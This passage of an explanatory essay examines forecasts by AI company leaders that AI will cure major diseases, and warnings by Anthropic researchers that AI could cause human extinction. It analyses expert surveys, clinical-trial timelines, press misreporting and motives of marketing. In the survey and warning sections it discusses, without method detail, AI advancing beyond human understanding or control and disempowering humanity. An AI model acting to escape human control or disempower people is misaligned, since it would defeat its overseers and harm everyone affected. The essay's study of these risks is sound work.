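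Emilia Javorsky, a physician, has made the fullest case against the promise. She works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI research. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence doesn't hold medicine back. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. When her father was dying of oesophageal cancer, she found that about 20% of patients survived for five years, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9%.

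Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. The doubling estimate measures the amount of knowledge, whereas Amodei is interested in rare insights. And if no human can keep up with the literature, a machine that can might be especially valuable. The oesophageal figures also understate progress against cancer overall. The US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke.

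The rising cost of developing drugs supports her more strongly. In a paper that argues for using AI to speed up medicine, OpenAI says this cost has long doubled roughly every nine years. Science and computing improved enormously over the same decades, evidently without making cures cheaper to develop.

Javorsky and Amodei disagree most directly about whether scientists are in short supply. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says there are already more scientists than laboratory space and funding can support. If so, a million virtual biologists would mostly be waiting to run experiments. Amodei thinks exceptional scientists are scarce, and that better ideas would make each experiment far more productive. Both could be partly right, in which case AI would speed up discovery, but by less than ten times.

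Javorsky also argues that biology has no basic rules for an AI to reason from, and that computer chips covering the whole Earth couldn't simulate even a minute of a human body's workings. That rules out calculating a cure from physics. An AI might still learn one from examples, which is how AlphaFold works, but getting enough of the right examples is difficult.

There may be more examples for cancer than the critics allow. Fidji Simo, who co-founded ChronicleBio, a company that builds biological datasets, agrees that in many areas the lack of data is a bigger obstacle than regulation. But according to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she is optimistic about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, images and patient outcomes. She thinks much less data exists for complex chronic diseases, and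 her company stands to gain if people accept this. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist whom Transformer quoted, is doubtful about existing data in general. He says nobody knows how to clean and categorise it all, or whether anyone can.

AI could run experiments to fill the gaps, as Amodei proposes, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research, which involves constant small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence and better hardware could make automated laboratories more realistic. However, a drug meant to lengthen life has to be tested on something that ages, such as a monkey, and these advances wouldn't make the animal age faster.

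### Proving that a cure works

Even a perfect cure would have to go through clinical trials, which OpenAI says now take nearly 7.5 years on average. At that speed, a treatment would have to enter trials by about mid-2029 to finish them by November 2036, when Amodei's forecast to investors ends. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year. If he is right, trials could start as late as 2035, which would give researchers over six more years to find cures.

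He believes this is possible because most trials are slow due to the small benefits of the drugs they test, and better drugs would prove themselves faster. The average cancer drug lengthens life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Suppose an aggressive cancer kills half of patients on the standard treatment within a year, and a trial gives that treatment to 100 patients and a new drug to another 100. About 50 people on the standard treatment will die during the year. If only 5 die on the new drug, it obviously works. If 45 die, the difference could easily be luck, and reliably detecting such a small benefit would take a trial of roughly 3,000 people.

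Amodei's other example is the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called on regulators to prepare for treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and not to be too sceptical of them.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, agrees that the system needs reform but thinks Amodei has missed part of the problem. She told Transformer that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it quicker to prove that it works. A trial measures a particular outcome, called its endpoint, and some endpoints take years to reach. If the endpoint is whether patients are still free of cancer after five years, the trial will last at least five years.

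Her objection is strongest for diseases that develop slowly. In the aggressive cancer example, a trial can show within a year that a very effective drug works, because so many untreated patients die in that time. But Amodei hoped for a way to prevent Alzheimer's, and if a drug does that only in people who start taking it 15 years before their symptoms would appear, a trial that runs until symptoms appear will take about 15 years, however good the drug is. The COVID-19 vaccines don't support his argument for such diseases, because the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers could count enough infections within months.

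Amodei accepts a version of this point about ageing. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he says that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, though no one could tell yet whether it had.

Both he and Teslo want endpoints that can be measured sooner, such as a change in a blood test that reliably predicts who will live longer. Researchers call such a measurable sign a biomarker. AI could help find good biomarkers, but only by learning from data on what eventually happened to patients. Past trials can provide some of that data, especially for cancer if Simo is right about the existing collections. Where they can't, researchers will have to run new trials at today's speed before they can find the biomarkers that would make later trials faster.

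Teslo and Amodei want different changes to clinical trials. Teslo wants more early-stage trials in humans, started sooner, so that researchers learn more quickly what happens in real patients. Amodei wants looser trial requirements for treatments that look very good.

Drug company executives reacted to the investor video much as Teslo had to Amodei's earlier proposals. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that they said AI can't bypass trials and approvals. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, went further and called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. The evidence doesn't establish that it's impossible, but it does make the forecast look much too confident for all four diseases together. The forecast is most believable for aggressive cancers, where a real cure would be obvious quickly, and least believable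 for conditions that take decades to appear.

### The record by late 2026

Transformer reported that no drug its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. That count depends on which drugs companies choose to describe that way, because they have used machine learning for years and rarely advertise every use of it. Moderna, for example, used machine learning to develop its cancer vaccine, and some people on X credited AI with discovering it, but the vaccine was in clinical trials before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

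AI did much more to create several drugs that have reached trials. Rentosertib, one of the best known, was developed by Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after 12 weeks, and those on a placebo slightly less. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug keeps people alive. It also tested a treatment for only one disease, and nobody described the drug as a cure.

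General-purpose models have begun to help with the early stages of drug design. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed minibinders, small proteins made to latch onto a particular target protein. Many medicines work this way. The designs worked in laboratory tests for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Designing a binder used to take months, though Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design* that specialised machine-learning models had already made the work much faster. A protein that sticks to its target in a laboratory may still be toxic, fail to reach the right organ, or make no difference to the disease.

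In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that builds AI tools for planning and designing drugs, for about $400 million in stock, according to R&D World. Spending that much is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are serious about medicine, but it is very little help in predicting when cures will arrive.

The gene-editing finding that Amodei shared in September is more directly relevant to his argument, because a new way to edit genes is the kind of general tool he thinks drives progress. So far, though, the finding is only a possible new mechanism for editing genes. Mion credited Claude with discovering the molecular machine, while Sina said Claude took part in the discovery. The difference matters because an AI that made the discovery alone would be closer to Amodei's virtual biologist than one that helped human scientists make it.

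The history of CRISPR suggests how long the rest might take. In 2012 researchers showed that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in November 2023, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. If a treatment took the same 11 years from the September announcement, it would arrive in 2037. Sickle cell disease was a relatively easy target, because it results from a fault in a single gene. To meet Amodei's November deadline, AI would need to shorten the 11 years only slightly, but for diseases whose causes scientists understand far less well.

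## What surveys find when they ask about both outcomes

Hubinger's estimate was about extinction and Amodei's forecast was about cures, so they can't show how often one person holds both views. Researchers can measure this by asking the same people about very good and very bad outcomes and keeping each person's answers together. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this in four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

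The 2023 survey had the most respondents. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. A 2024 preprint with the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, gives some of the numbers in more detail.

### The sample and the question

Grace and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences or in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses (15%). In a small trial beforehand, they offered some people $50, or an equal donation to charity, and others nothing. Those offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.

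The key question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines "will at some point exist", then say how positive or negative they expected the overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five options. The table lists the options, lightly reworded, with the medians and means of the 2,704 answers from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

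| Impact | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example rapid growth in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Neutral, more or less | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average. They differ most for the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes because a minority of people gave those outcomes very high chances, which raise the mean but not the median. Suppose five people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 30%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9%, as in the survey. Answers of 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70% for an extremely good outcome would give the survey's median of 10% and mean of 23%.

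The means add up to 100%, because each person's answers do. The medians add up to only 75%, so together they don't describe a typical researcher's views. The median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect one, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) corrects.

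### Hope and fear in the same answers

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

Optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster therefore made up about a third of the whole sample (48% of 68%). Optimists were less worried than the other respondents. Since 58% of all respondents gave disaster at least a 5% chance, about 78% of those who weren't optimists must have done so. But optimists were almost evenly split on whether the chance was that high.

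Surveys that ask for a single overall opinion don't show whether a respondent thinks both outcomes are possible. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, in which 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. A professor who saw a 60% chance of good outcomes and a 10% chance of extinction would probably have ticked "somewhat optimistic", and the results would not have shown the 10%.

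AI Impacts wrote in its own summary of the 2023 results that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The results support this only if a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome counts as "high hopes", and most people would call that a slim hope. The people whose views need explaining are those who see at least a 10% chance of extinction and also expect great benefits.

The totals don't show how many respondents gave a substantial chance to both outcomes. In the five-way question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and at least half gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely good one. The overlap could be anything from nobody to everyone in the first group. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online, so anyone could count the respondents who gave, for instance, at least 10% to the worst outcome and at least 50% to the best.

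### How the wording changed the answers

Near the end of the survey, each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table compares these questions with the five-way question, using figures from both versions of the article.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
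|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad impact, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

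The last column includes people who answered exactly 10%, although the article's text sometimes says "greater than 10%".

In the last two rows, people gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves. But the groups were random and fairly large, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size between the means, and the 2022 survey found a similar gap. Perhaps naming a cause made disaster easier to imagine.

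The mean estimate of disaster was also much lower in the five-way question (9%) than in the direct question with no time limit (16.2%). The five-way question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates. One explanation is that people who have to divide 100% among five options tend to put something on each, leaving less for disaster. Another is that some respondents answered the two questions consistently but regarded permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", perhaps because they imagined a comfortable life under the machines.

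Limiting the question to 100 years made little difference. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the median stayed at 5%. Most of those who feared a disaster may have expected it within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. None of the four questions was about the next ten years, the period in Hubinger's estimate.

These differences are small compared with the one Karger and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. The much lower answers came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers respond similarly, many who wrote "5%" may have meant a far smaller probability.

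AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticisms of the surveys, gives reasons to doubt this. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even less likely to stand for a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other rare dangers, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. But nobody has repeated the lightning experiment with AI researchers, which would be the obvious test.

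### What the five-way question can't show

Because the answers had to total 100%, the question can't reveal whether a researcher's beliefs are incoherent. Suppose a researcher would say 70% if asked only about an extremely good outcome, and 40% if asked only about an extremely bad one. These beliefs conflict, since the long-run impact can't be both. But to complete the survey, the researcher would have to lower at least one of the numbers, which would hide the conflict. The results therefore show that thousands of researchers can write down a coherent forecast that gives some probability to both extremes, but not that they are coherent when they talk about cures one day and extinction the next.

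The five options are also mutually exclusive, although AI could both cure diseases and cause extinction. If AI cured most diseases in 2035 and killed everyone in 2045, its long-run impact would be extremely bad. A respondent who was certain of this would put 100% on the worst option, and their answer wouldn't show that they also expected the cures.

The question's example of an "extremely good" outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, which could happen without AI curing most diseases. Someone confident that AI will cure cancer might also choose "on balance good" because they expect it to put most people out of work. The median of 10% for an extremely good outcome is therefore weak evidence of how likely researchers thought the cures were, and their estimates for cures could have been much higher.

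The worst option is also vague, which AI Impacts lists among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their comments, and Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave this option. So the often-quoted "5% chance of extinction" is probably higher than the median researcher's estimate for extinction itself.

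The question doesn't specify a date either. Respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, long after the deadlines in Amodei's and Hubinger's predictions. When the survey asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was 2116. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey* that this contrast makes no sense, because machines that outperform people at every task could also do every job. He suggested taking the 2047 forecast seriously and mostly ignoring the other. Even the 2047 forecast depended on the wording. People asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it about 17 years away on average, while the answers of people asked for probabilities at fixed dates implied about 34 years.

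Most authors at AI conferences don't work at frontier developers. AI Impacts compared answers from industry and academia, and the median risk estimate was at least 5% in both groups. But "industry" covers every company that publishes AI research, including car makers and banks, so the industry median is a poor guide to what people at Anthropic or OpenAI think.

### The 85% who didn't answer

When Grace posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly objected to the response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently from those who did.

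If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 17%, not 38%. That would be a big correction, but 17% would still be a lot.

AI Impacts replies that a response rate of 15% is respectable for such a large survey of specialists. An analysis of 199 surveys suggested a rate of around 10% when invitations go to more than 20,000 people, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger, had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts therefore did its job well by the usual standards, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

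Its better reply is that only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If worried people had been especially likely to take the survey, we would expect many respondents to have had a strong interest in the subject. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey in order to warn others.

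This is good evidence for the median but somewhat weaker evidence for the 38%, since two groups can have the same median even if one has many more people at the high end. Still, a threefold difference in response rates seems unlikely when the invitation didn't mention risk.

AI Impacts also compared the people who responded with those who didn't. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, and the women who did expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher estimates for extinction or disempowerment. Having too few women would make the survey's estimate of the risk too high, while having too few people with first degrees from Asia would make it too low.

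About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few could have quit partway for the reason some critics suspected, that they found talk of extinction silly. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they saw at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, counting them would lower the share who gave it at least 10% only from 38% to about 32%.

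The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because early questions could have put disaster in people's minds. Grace notes that half of the respondents answered questions about more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The direct questions about extinction came at the end, after everyone had seen human extinction as an example in the five-way question. This may be another reason the direct questions produced higher numbers. Because respondents were assigned to questions at random, comparing the half who saw the ordinary dangers first with the half who didn't would show whether the order affected the five-way answers.

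*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The survey adapted AI Impacts' direct question with no time limit. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who was sampled.

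### Trends and other surveys

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median chance respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and then stayed there. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% throughout, but the share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed. With no time limit, the mean estimate was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. If researchers had really become less afraid, those answers should have fallen too.

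The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have moved closer again. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

Professional forecasters have been much less worried than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events, and 3% among AI experts. Fifteen specialists in threats to humanity's survival gave 4.75%. The AI experts' 3% isn't clearly different from AI Impacts' 5%, because the institute asked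 only about extinction, and only by 2100, and its estimate for the AI experts was very uncertain. The gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts is harder to explain.

The institute also has an expert panel called LEAP, which covers both AI risk and medical progress. To show whether the same people expect both outcomes, such a panel would have to report each person's two answers together. The averages could look the same whether half the members expected cures and the other half disaster, or every member thought both were possible.

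On the hopeful side, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Almost all of them thought AI would bring it sooner. This is much less than expecting cures, because the 97.6% would include someone who thought AI would save six months as well as someone who thought it would save nine years.

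Researchers may now be keener to slow down than they were in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions were different, though, and a person could welcome faster AI progress in general while still wanting the most advanced work to slow down. People who want to slow down can also have high hopes for AI, because someone who expects enormous benefits has more to lose from a disaster along the way.

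None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier developers and asked them about both outcomes. But 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. The statement begins by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", then warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

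More than a thousand people in the industry have publicly endorsed a short statement that expresses both a hope and a fear. But the statement mentions neither extinction nor disease and, like the 2023 statement on extinction, it gives no probability. The signatures also don't show what proportion of staff agree, because the list leaves out people who disagreed or were afraid to sign.

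## How the claims are reported, and whether they are marketing

Most people come across these claims in a headline, a talk or a film. By then the date, the event or the number of people making a claim may have changed, often without anyone making anything up.

### From "the next decade" to "this decade"

On the night of 8 September, three Anthropic researchers gave three different time frames. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen "in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted all three correctly, but opened by reporting that all three had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

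That opening is defensible, because it contains no probability and Hubinger had begun his post by calling Coxon correct. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), which relied on Axios, likewise described all three as warning of death for everyone "before the decade is over". Chen (2026) made a real error in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combining Hubinger's probability with Coxon's earlier deadline and crediting Coxon with both. The host Geoff Bennett seems to have made a similar mistake on a programme that Twin Cities PBS carried. In a conversation about Coxon, he attributed "a roughly 10 percent chance" to what "he says", which also turned Hubinger's minimum into a best guess.

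The date makes a big difference. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by September 2030. If the yearly risk started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled every year, as in the earlier example, the chance by then would be about 0.15%. Hubinger may think most of the danger comes early, which would make Chen's headline closer to correct, but he didn't say so.

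Raw Story and Chen both quoted Hubinger further down the page, so readers who got that far could have noticed the mismatch. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" and "within the next decade" in consecutive sentences. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was unusual in pointing out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's. It also included his clarification that he considers today's models low-risk and is worried about later ones that improve themselves.

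### Amodei's 25%

Reporters have both exaggerated and softened Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In its report of the interview, Axios defined p(doom), which he had been asked for, as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", so readers would naturally have taken his answer as a probability of extinction. Three months earlier, an Axios column had cited estimates of 10–25% from Amodei and 20% from Musk, and concluded that the makers of AI put the chance that it "wipes away our species" at between one in ten and one in five.

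Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, made the same change by adding a phrase in brackets. Right after giving Hinton's odds of human extinction, she wrote that Amodei saw a 25% chance of the future "(i.e., our existence)" going really, really badly.

The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* presented the 25% as the chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". But Amodei discussed jobs separately in the interview, warning that unemployment could reach double digits, and he didn't give that a 25% chance. The same article later called the figure a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the figure more broadly, listing threats to societal systems and badly misused AI alongside existential risks. That was also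 a guess at what he meant, because Amodei gave no breakdown in the interview.

### "Half of AI researchers"

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made this the main argument of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in *Time*. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes both versions. BroBible used a third version as the headline of its article about Harris's talk, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

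| Version | What it kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | At least 10%; extinction; losing control of AI | Disempowerment as an alternative to extinction |
| Tegmark | At least 10%; extinction | Also lost the cause |
| BroBible's headline | Extinction | Also lost the 10% |

Without the 10% figure, the claim covers anyone who thinks extinction is possible at all, but a casual reader could easily think that half of researchers expect it.

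Upcarta's article also disputes the claim by citing a response rate of 4% for this question. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 responded to the survey and 162 answered the question. The count of 162 is right, but the 4% is misleading because AI Impacts assigned its extinction questions to random subsets of respondents, and most of the 738 never saw this one. AI Impacts says that in the 2023 survey, which used much the same method, an average of 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it. The relevant response rate is therefore the survey's overall 17%.

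The group of 162 was small but random, so if half of them gave at least 10%, the true share among everyone who took the survey was probably between 42% and 58%. In the 2023 survey, a group four times as large answered the same question, and 51% gave at least 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents to a more general question also gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, so the finding that about half were this worried doesn't depend on the 162.

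The bigger problems are who responded and which question people quote. The invited researchers had all published at one of two conferences, and more than four-fifths of them didn't take part. AI Impacts also asked a different random group about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5%. Someone quoting that question could truthfully have said that half of the researchers who answered it put the danger at 5% or less.

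Some journalists have handled these surveys carefully. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is hostile to the 2023 survey but correctly reports that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gave both medians from 2022 and kept the wording about similarly severe outcomes. She then called the 10% close to Hubinger's figure. The numbers are close, but his covers ten years, while the survey question had no time limit.

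### How the setting shapes the answer

Some of the confusion starts when an interviewer asks for a p(doom), because a speaker on a stage then has a few seconds to reduce a range of outcomes to one number. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, refused to give one. "It's not zero," she told Royle, adding that anything more precise would be guessing. Nearly everyone who thinks extinction is possible could say the same, but it still became a headline about a warning. The headline left out the benefits, although Ibrahim said in the same interview that two questions keep her up at night: whether her company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing everything it can to get the benefits.

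Hubinger was replying on social media to Coxon's post about the end of the decade, so a hurried reader could easily assume that his number applied to the same date. He put his reassurance about current models in a separate post, so a screenshot of the first post would leave it out.

An essay gives its author room to state the conditions attached to a prediction. Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI was 38 pages long, and Anthropic gave Axios a copy before publication. Axios's summary was alarming, but it included his main condition, that the damage would come without "smart, speedy intervention".

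People selling shares have reason to leave out the conditions on the hopeful claim, as Amodei did in his November video for investors. A company selling shares in the United States must also publish a prospectus disclosing the risks, which Nolan noted could include existential ones. Investors could therefore hear about the cures from Amodei himself but had to look for the dangers in the prospectus.

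### *The AI Doc*

In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the director Daniel Roher, anxious about the future his child will grow up in, interviews well-known people on different sides of the argument. According to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the film splits them into true believers, such as Altman and Amodei, and critics, such as Harris and the linguist Emily Bender. Engadget's reviewer found it easy to feel whiplash as the film cut from people who expect a utopia to people who expect the end of humanity.

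The film's division of these people into two groups is a poor guide to what they believe. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Bender is a severe critic of AI companies, but she regards talk of superintelligence as hype and isn't predicting that it will kill anyone. The groups make more sense as a division over whether the companies deserve trust, since Harris and Amodei could give the same probability of catastrophe and still be in different groups.

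Roher ends up calling himself an "apocaloptimist". He thinks AI is dangerous, but that people can still shape where it goes, partly by refusing to accept that human-level AI is inevitable. The term is mostly about people's influence over AI, so it wouldn't describe a researcher who saw a 10% chance of extinction and a good chance of cures but thought nobody could change either probability.

### The case that it is marketing

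Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day, and that many people read Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone could also do a great deal of paid work. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and in September it was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Fear might also lead to regulation that a rich company could afford and a small rival couldn't. A company known for its caution has an extra reason to say that AI is dangerous, because its caution is worth paying for only if that's true.

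This is evidence of a motive, but Hubinger's post would be a strange advertisement, because a good one would say that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic knows how to make it safe. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Marks said that he was writing in a personal capacity, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Coxon, who had just quit, accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly.

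The predictions of cures have a simpler commercial purpose. By September, data centres, electricity bills and fear of job losses had made AI a major issue in the US midterm elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* quoted Altman as saying the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining the benefits. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was trying to reassure investors before the share sale by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers of digital health companies, told Axios that the industry's move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" and also a way to find new sources of income.

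Companies are investing heavily in AI drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spin-off, recently raised $2.1 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion laboratory together. The promise of cures is therefore unlikely to be only talk, though a few profitable drugs would justify the investment even if nobody involved expected to cure most diseases.

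Amodei anticipated this criticism in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits before partly because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist. He published that essay two years before the share sale, which counts against the idea that he invented the hope of cures to sell stock. The sale is a better explanation for how confidently he stated that hope in November. He had admitted in August that the industry hadn't yet delivered, and nothing in the public record of AI medicine between then and November justified so much more confidence.

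### The replies

Some of the warnings are older than the companies or their products. In February 2015, ten months before the founding of OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg gave his estimate of 5–50% in 2011, when DeepMind was a start-up with nothing to sell. This is good evidence that nobody invented the fear to promote today's products. It is weaker evidence about Altman's motives, because he may already have been thinking about how to attract donors and engineers to a laboratory devoted to safe AI. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or the warning may have stopped being useful to him.

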